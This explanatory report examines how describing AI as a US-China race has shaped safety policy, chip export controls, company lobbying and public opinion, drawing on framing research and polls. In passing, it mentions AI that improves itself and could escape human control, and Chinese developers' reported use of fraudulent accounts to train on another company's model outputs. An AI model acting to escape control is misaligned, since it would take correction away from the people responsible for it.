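# How Race Framing in Elite Discourse Has Shifted AI Safety Policy and Funding

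## What is race framing, and how could it change safety policy?

Race framing is the practice of describing the development of a technology as a contest between nations, with a winner, a loser and grave stakes. Politicians, executives and commentators have talked this way about satellites, computers and, in the last decade, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the talk that could affect policy is elite discourse, meaning what officials, legislators, executives, investors, leading experts and major media say about policy, in public or to one another. Race framing could affect AI safety because testing a system for dangers takes time and money, and people who believe their country is in a race have a motive to resist spending either. However, it is surprisingly hard to establish what this talk has actually changed.

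Most of the evidence comes from four episodes. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans still use "Sputnik moment" for any event that suddenly seems to show that a rival has caught up or gone ahead. In 1982, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at what looked like a much lower cost.

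### What a frame picks out

The usual definition of framing comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993), an essay in communication studies. A speaker frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable than the rest, which promotes one reading of it. In a complete frame, the speaker defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy, although many texts include only one or two of these.

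OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included all four parts of a frame in its March 2025 advice to the US government on AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the race argument, quotes the key passages. The problem OpenAI described was that America might lose its lead, and the cause was a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It made a moral judgment by contrasting American-led AI with "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Its proposed remedy was a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and it complained that a patchwork of AI regulations would slow innovation.

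Emphasis can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options by how many people would die. Only 22 percent chose the certain program when it was presented as 400 deaths. Choosing a response to an imaginary disease is very different from voting in Congress, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

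Frames also shape opinion by leaving things out. Entman observed that before the Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, talk of a race draws attention to who is ahead and away from dangers that would hurt both sides. But it doesn't settle which policy people support. Abiri finds that Republicans cite the race to argue against overregulation, while Democrats cite it to argue for well-designed guardrails, which they think would help America lead. Someone could firmly believe there is a race and still want stricter testing, because they think a disaster at home would let the rival take the lead.

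Competition is different from race framing and can exist without it. Norway and Chile sell farmed salmon to many of the same buyers without treating the trade as a test of national survival. The defense think tank CNAS (2021) judged that nations were clearly competing to develop and adopt military AI, but that the phrase "arms race" did not fit the facts. People can also talk about a race before one has begun. CNAS quotes Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who was calling in 2018 for more spending on AI, as saying that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it".

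Race framing has an effect when describing the competition as a race changes someone's decision. If the US government would have spent the same money simply because the Chinese government was spending, then competition, not the framing, caused the spending.

Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, use a wider category, the "competition frame", which covers companies as well as nations and includes phrases as mild as "battle for talent". They would count a story about Google chasing OpenAI, which is not race framing in the national sense. They also sort uses by whether the speaker wants to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticize the frame. Distinctions like these keep the idea specific enough to be useful. According to an AURA Lab overview, critics of framing theory complain that the term sometimes covers everything and therefore explains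 little.

### Three routes from words to policy

**Opening a window for new spending.** In a 1984 book on how governments come to take up an issue, the political scientist John Kingdon described three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policy ideas that people have already worked out, and politics, such as the national mood. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes a policy window as a chance, often brief, to join the three. The person who joins them is usually a "policy entrepreneur", who has put time and energy into a favored solution. Kingdon wrote that such people "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

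The classic example is the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which brought federal money into education after decades of strong resistance in the Senate. STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* (2021) reports that the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee wrote to his chairman on the day Sputnik first orbited the earth. However, a policy window is much easier to spot once a law has passed. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that researchers often fail to define and measure the framework's terms consistently.

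Race framing can be used to argue against rules that slow development. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri calls giving up regulation for a lead the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that speed produces a lasting lead, that rules actually slow companies down, and that the lead makes the country safer on balance, even after counting the dangers that the missing rules would have prevented.

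Abiri rejects all three. For instance, Abiri disputes the lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Someone who takes the race seriously could reply that a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if a decisive capability arrived during those months. So the disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do, and how suddenly, and past performance gaps can't settle that.

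Race framing can convince a rival that it must race too. Scholars of international politics call the general pattern the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they take steps of their own, and everybody ends up less secure. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI rhetoric, arguing that an us-versus-them message wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to join a risky race.

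A single date shows how such statements travel. China's AI plan of July 2017 included the aim of leading the world by 2030, as the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted at the time, and eight years later OpenAI was warning Washington about a party that meant to overtake America by 2030. Chinese officials point back across the Pacific. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. Exchanges like this show each side using the other's words and deeds. They do not show that either would have spent less in silence. (Formal models of racing, which work out when competitors will cut corners, deal with a narrower problem.)

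### When an issue becomes a matter of survival

Safety rules ordinarily go through political bargaining, in which companies lobby about the cost, legislators trade amendments, and committees weaken some clauses and keep others. The theorists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver used the term securitization for the process that takes an issue out of this bargaining. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* compares saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the word is itself an act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to do whatever it takes to block it. This claim has force because survival takes priority over every other question, so arguing over the cost of a reporting requirement seems frivolous if the state may not survive the decade.

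The size of the danger does not decide which issues get this treatment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a guide to the theory, points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Societies put up with the accidents, while governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. Abiri argues that in AI, equating technological leadership with national security turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of survival. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the cold war comparison largely to the securitization of AI.

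A speaker can try this and fail, because the theory requires an audience to accept the claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, finds the theory vague about which audience must accept it and how to tell whether they have. It discusses the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the British prime minister, Tony Blair, did not persuade the public but won a vote in Parliament, which gave the government its formal mandate. For an AI bill, the decisive audience may be a committee, or one governor with a veto. One scholar in the review suggests treating a change of policy as the sign that the audience has agreed. Using that test to measure the effects of race framing would be circular, because the new policy would be both the evidence that the framing succeeded and the outcome that the framing is supposed to explain.

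Security language does not always work against safety. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzed 25 American texts and distinguished talk of threats, which features an adversary and is used to justify exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which features a hazard and is used to justify precaution. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly about risk. About 20 percent of the labels the study assigned to the order's text were for regulation, and under 2 percent were for militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, about 3 percent of the labels were for regulation and almost 11 percent were for militarization.

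Even a measure aimed at an adversary can have good side effects. If Washington made AI companies guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that China could not copy them, the same security would also keep the weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that much depends on which threat a government has in mind and how it responds. They say a state that worries mainly about dangerous systems may protect its rivals too, whereas one focused on beating its rivals is more likely to act with less caution.

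### Rules, money and company conduct

Race framing could affect safety in three areas. The most visible is AI safety policy, which consists of the laws, orders, standards and public bodies meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. These bodies include AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments and study their risks. (The American and British institutes changed their names in 2025.) Race framing might kill a rule, weaken it or help block it through preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

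Safety funding is public, philanthropic or company money for research and testing meant to make AI systems safe rather than more capable. A government alarmed about China could double its AI budget without spending any more on safety. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, holds that arms-race framing shapes budgetary priorities, military planning and industrial policy, but that claim is little evidence of whether the framing raises or lowers safety funding.

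Company conduct covers what firms do when no law compels them, such as how long they test a model before release and how many people they assign to testing. Many have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company under pressure might rewrite its framework, or keep the text and apply it less strictly, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

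AI safety did not exist as a field in 1957 or 1982, so the older episodes need stand-ins. For the 1950s, the nearest equivalent is nuclear arms control, the effort to limit weapons that could have destroyed both sides. For the 1980s, it is the reliability of military software, meaning whether the armed forces could trust a computer to recognize an attack or guide a weapon without a fatal error. Neither is a close match. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. Engineers can often trace a fault in conventional software to particular lines of code, which is seldom possible with a modern AI model. The comparison is still useful because in both cases some people were trying to prevent a catastrophe from a powerful technology while others urged them to hurry.

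### Why "afterward" does not mean "because"

The education act followed Sputnik by less than a year, but the timing alone doesn't show that the alarm caused the act. The effect of the race framing is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without that framing. Nobody can observe a 1958 in which Americans took Sputnik calmly, so historians have to estimate the counterfactual.

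A confounder, another cause that could have produced the same result at the same time, can ruin the estimate. For the education act, the baby boom is an obvious one. WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* reports that children were overwhelming local schools after the war and that many people wanted the federal government to step in. Those children would have needed classrooms and teachers even without Sputnik. Carl Elliott of Alabama, the congressman who drafted the bill, had also wanted federal scholarships since his election in 1948.

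The idea for the law predated the alarm over Sputnik. The alarm may have won the votes to pass it, or it may have affected only the timing and the word "Defense" in the title. Elliott's long wait fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur who has a solution ready. Sputnik plausibly broke a deadlock, given the decades of Senate resistance, but the schools were so crowded that the deadlock may have been about to break anyway.

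The effect of race framing on AI rules is also hard to isolate because people who talk about a race often already wanted a particular policy. A company that already dislikes a safety bill has good reason to bring up China. If the bill then fails, the race talk may look like the cause, although ordinary lobbying over costs may have been enough to defeat it. Dates settle some cases, since a warning about a race cannot have caused an earlier decision. Comparing governments can help in other cases. If two governments hear the same warning, and only the one with newly elected leaders cuts its safety rules, the election is the more likely cause.

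## Who describes AI as a race, how often, and are they right?

The best counts of race framing come from two CSET studies, and neither goes past 2020. By then, competition was the most common of the four AI framings the researchers looked for in American news, but it appeared in little more than 1% of articles that mentioned AI. Talk of a race has since become routine in Washington, where people use it to argue for contradictory policies. Whether they are right about China depends on what they think the countries are racing to achieve.

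### Counting the frame

In the earlier study, *Mainframes*, CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defense site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They sorted each use of the competition frame by its purpose. Most uses were meant to explain the state of the world. A growing share were meant to motivate a change or criticize the frame itself, and both were more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters. The Americans who most often appeared alongside motivational uses came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense, so many of them either had a say in defense spending or could hope to benefit from it.

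For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched much more widely. Among 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, they found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They detected the competition frame by looking for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". They ran similar searches for three other frames: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

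The competition frame appeared 1,702 times over the whole period, compared with 688 for the world without work, 670 for the gold rush and 480 for killer robots. In 2020, it appeared 728 times, almost as often as the other three combined, but that was only 1.3 percent of the year's articles about AI. Most of the rest had no identifiable frame, and many were plain financial reporting.

This method probably both overcounts and undercounts race framing. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. AI companies made up about 36 percent of the organizations mentioned in competition articles, and foreign governments made up 1.4 percent. So a good part of what the search caught was probably business rivalry. The search would also miss an article that warned at length about China overtaking America if those words didn't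 appear near "AI".

In both studies, the race frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015. It then fell in the first study's three outlets, which the researchers took as a sign that reporting had become more varied, but leveled out in the second study's broader collection. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that tougher talk among foreign-policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged general audiences to see AI as a competition. The timing fits, but they did not test the idea. The comparison between specialist and general outlets is also imperfect, because it groups Reuters, a general news agency, with the specialists.

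There seems to be no comparable count of news, congressional hearings, speeches or company filings for the years since 2020. That is a serious gap, because ChatGPT, the American export controls on AI chips and DeepSeek's R1 all date from those years. The closest recent work describes race talk but doesn't measure how often it occurs. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies an "AI nationalism" that ties AI to American business and democracy and leaves little room for criticism. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Four frames dominated, including one that Stone calls "Journey-Race", but a single sample can't show whether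 a frame is becoming more common.

Reporting suggests that members of Congress often describe AI as a race. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, the Republican congressman Blake Moore complained in January 2026 that members kept saying America had to win the AI race with China, and asked what strategies they had. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Ted Cruz was already warning about ceding AI leadership to China and Russia in the fall of 2016.

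### What speakers wanted from it

In 2017, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, retells the story from the New Yorker. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese program. One official concluded that the story was a sales pitch, though Altman may have believed it. Unlike most claims about a race, this one was specific enough to check, because it named a program that intelligence agencies could look for.

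Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, used the race frame to resist regulation. In April 2018, senators questioned him after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he warned that the US would fall behind Chinese competitors if its rules held back innovation in areas such as facial recognition. His notes for the hearing, which Abiri quotes, also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

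Zuckerberg strayed from this message during the hearing. Senator Dan Sullivan asked a friendly question suggesting that only America could have produced a company like Facebook. Zuckerberg began by praising Chinese internet companies, and Fortune (2018) reports that Sullivan laughed and said, "You're supposed to say yes to this question."

By March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, leading companies were making this kind of argument in writing. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission. Transformer found that the company brought China into every policy proposal, including building data centers faster, using AI more in government and loosening copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.

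Other companies asked for different things in the passages Abiri quotes. Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. Amazon wrote more mildly that open markets and "technological dynamism" served the country's economic and security interests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported strengthening American "dominance" and warned that an energy shortage might force developers to move abroad. But it also used national competition to argue that federal agencies should be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, whereas OpenAI used it to oppose state regulation.

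People who describe AI as a race disagree most over whether China should have access to advanced chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to the best chips and to the machines that make them. Transformer traces the policy partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain an irreversible advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips too.

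These positions depend on different ideas of what winning means. If the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others, keeping chips from China could decide the outcome. If the prize is the largest share of the world market, every chip Nvidia sells in China helps America win. The same disagreement divides Congress. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, accuses the administration of giving away America's advantage by allowing chip exports, while Brian Mast, a Republican, promoted a chip-tracking bill as a way of "winning the AI arms race".

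People have also used the race to argue for policies that have little to do with chips. Roll Call describes Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, using it to argue for more coal. Brett Guthrie, also a Kentucky Republican, invoked it while discussing a bill that would let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that Congress should judge each policy it has been used to "unlock" on the policy's own merits.

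### Is China racing to build general AI?

Much of the case against the race story comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave warned that the story carried risks, such as encouraging developers to cut corners on safety. By 2025 he had gone further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the story, in which China and America are competing for global dominance, comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how China talks about AI or develops it. He adds that many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from it, through investments or looser rules. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

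People with money at stake can still be right, so the argument depends on what China is doing. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), as Transformer points out. It mainly aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, partly to boost the economy and partly to cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI by Silicon Valley's methods would probably require.

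Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, that the United States is spending over a trillion dollars a year on AI, while China is spending $50 billion to $80 billion. Yet Chinese models score within two or three percent of American ones on standard tests. Graylin concludes that China has not made America's bet on AGI. But a country that can copy the leader cheaply might also spend little and still intend to overtake it later, which would be more worrying.

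The critics are not entirely independent of one another. Transformer discloses that its article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, which focuses partly on global catastrophes. The foundation has funded CSET and the think tank RAND, which the article lists among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. So it has supported people on several sides of this argument, including the center that counted the frames.

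The critics also disagree about Beijing. Abiri, who teaches law in China, thinks Chinese leaders have their own race narrative. In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. The computer scientist Gao Wen has described AI in the *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition among major powers. Abiri also sees the effects of this narrative in Chinese law, where regulators in July 2023 dropped a draft requirement that companies get a license before offering any generative AI service. But Abiri concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and rule changes, because its internal debates are closed.

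China dropped some requirements from those rules, but companies still have to file their algorithms with the government and pass security assessments. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the country's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and that China regulates AI more heavily than Europe does. This weakens the argument that America can't slow down because China won't. But the checks cover propaganda as well as safety, and a model that passes a test of its political messages could still help someone make a weapon. The number of models checked is therefore weak evidence of how well China guards against the worst dangers.

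Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the model developer Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, although Transformer notes that they have far less money for it. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

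There is good evidence that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of how the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained their models on answers from Anthropic's, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on China, but its figures are specific, and Arbel and Tokson accept them even though they reject the race framing.

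In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. But they limit this judgment to China's public statements and actions, and public documents such as a Five-Year Plan would not reveal a secret program. They also doubt that the US has been racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The available evidence points much more strongly to a close commercial and military competition than to a Chinese government sprint to AGI.

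### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of racing can argue that even if Beijing does not want AGI today, it might once the technology's military value becomes obvious, and that by then a lost lead could be impossible to recover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize AGI's importance. A 2026 plan that omits AGI is weak evidence against that prediction.

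Aschenbrenner also made what is probably the best safety argument for racing. When countries or companies are nearly tied, they can't easily pause to fix a dangerous system, because any of them could lose by stopping. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, and spend the extra months making its AI safe. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

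Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for supporting democracy, and those that refused would face a stronger military alliance. Unlike a purely national race, this plan would let rivals join the winners. But to join, authoritarian governments would have to accept a change that would end their rule, and they may prefer to build their own AI.

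Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American lead would work as Aschenbrenner hopes. China would have to let the United States approach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, and would itself have to want such rules. They find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligent system would share human goals. They also note that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States. The plan depends on the United States choosing to slow down near the end, when the temptation to keep going may be greatest.

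The deeper disagreement is about whether a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson argue that it wouldn't, because AI knowledge leaks too fast. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computing time reasoning before it answered. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A breakthrough can therefore speed up the followers as well as the leader. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software.

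The main exception would be an AI system that could improve itself. If each version built a better one faster than the last, a lead of a few months might grow too large to close. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues are less confident because AI coding agents already do a crucial share of the engineering at AI companies, which may be an early stage of the process. If they are right, the defenders' fear of finishing second is more reasonable, and so is the fear of building something nobody can control.

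Politicians of both parties usually make a simpler argument, about power and values. Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, has warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and in education. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent. Lang therefore wants other countries to adopt American technology. This argument does not depend on reaching AGI, since a country could gain influence from leading without getting there. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article on the racial side of arms-race talk, objects that such language often casts China and the West as opposed civilizations and revives old fears of Asian domination. That is a reason to describe China carefully, but it does not answer Lang's specific complaints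 about surveillance and censorship.

Even if the lead matters, it doesn't follow that safety rules endanger it. Abiri grants for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether dropping the rules would make them safer. In the near term, Abiri expects fewer rules to mean more cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda. Later, advanced models could help small groups produce biological weapons, which makes checks on orders for synthetic DNA more valuable. If AGI arrives, a government that has dismantled its means of oversight will be less likely to keep the system under control. Defenders could accept much of this and reply that a particular rule is badly written or too slow. They would then be debating that rule's benefits and drawbacks, as Arbel and Tokson think they should. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has gone much further, saying of military AI that the "risks of not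 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Statements like that reach China too. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it fits the fear that describing AI as a race can help create one. There are also signs of cooperation. In 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead them for the United States, although he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

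## Does hearing about a race change what the public wants?

Executives and politicians have told Americans for years that their country is in an AI race with China. Most Americans would like to lead it, but when a pollster makes them choose between keeping the lead and having stricter rules, most choose the rules. It is less clear whether race talk has changed their opinions, because ordinary polls can't separate its effect from that of everything else people have heard. In a randomized experiment, researchers show randomly assigned groups different messages and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

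### An experiment from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the early benchmark experiment at Oxford and published it in January 2019. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, the survey firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which kept them from searching the data for a striking result.

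All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others each read one of three additional messages. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* includes their full text.

In the nationalist message, military and technology leaders urged the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning the AI arms race". The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the "most likely cause of World War Three". The common-humanity message opened with the same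 warning but ended by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a catastrophe but thought researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the US should "invest more in AI military capabilities" to keep up with China, even if that risked making the arms race worse. The other was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to prevent the dangers of such a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

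| Message added | Agree: more military AI | Disagree: more military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This is a relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The nationalist message, the closest of the three to what politicians usually say, had no detectable effect on either statement.

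The only message that moved people was a warning against racing, and even that result is uncertain. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, so at the usual statistical threshold there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but changed nothing. Perhaps Musk's line about a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning.

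The nationalist message's failure to shift opinion doesn't prove much either. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four points. A bigger problem is that the control group had also just read about an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe were testing whether extra alarm moves people who already have the race in mind, rather than comparing race framing with no race framing. Neither statement directly addressed whether the government should regulate AI companies at home.

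Newer experiments have come close to answering this question but haven't settled it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a conjoint experiment in seven countries, which varied the features of proposed rules to see which ones people preferred. This can show what kind of regulation people want, but not whether a warning about China would change their minds. The same survey found that support for regulating AI was among the strongest in China, Britain and the United States.

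A much smaller test, described in the post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* on the forum LessWrong, did use a race scenario. The experimenter asked about half of the 42 volunteers to imagine being president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Groups of about 21 are too small to detect any but a very large effect, and the test measured whether people expected cooperation, not whether they wanted it.

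### A poll that asked twice

The largest shift comes from an older poll by America's New Majority Project, which publishes its results with advice on how to use them. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that would limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19 percent preferred policies that would allow it. After the pollsters had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for allowing it rose 14 points, to 33 percent, and support for limits fell to 50 percent.

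This poll is the best available sign that talk of a race with China can weaken support for restrictions, and its question was closer to AI regulation than Zhang and Dafoe's were. But it had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some people change their answers when asked again. Repeating a question after a warning also hints at the answer the pollster expects. Finally, respondents heard only one side, whereas in a real debate over a bill, somebody would reply that an unsafe system could do Americans more harm than a Chinese lead.

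Even if mentioning China caused the whole shift, limits still led by 17 points. The project acknowledges in its advice that rapid development is "still a minority position". A shift of this size could matter in a close vote or in a district where opinion was already divided, but it would not give a politician a national majority for dropping the rules.

### Leading, and what it might cost

Polls differ widely on how much Americans care about the race, partly because they offer different answer options. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. A year later, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that only 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very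 important.

The two surveys' scales are too different to tell whether this apparent drop in enthusiasm reflects a change in opinion. Pew offered a middle option, "somewhat" important, which another 34 percent chose, so 77 percent attached at least some importance to leading.

RAND took its results as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans share the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win. This conclusion goes further than the data, because neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up for the country to lead in AI.

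Pew also found that 36 percent of respondents thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Another third weren't sure. This perception predates DeepSeek. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked separate groups to rate each country's AI research, and 53 percent rated China's above average or best in the world, compared with 46 percent for the United States. Many Americans already believe that China has caught up, but this hasn't made most of the country want to hurry.

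In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

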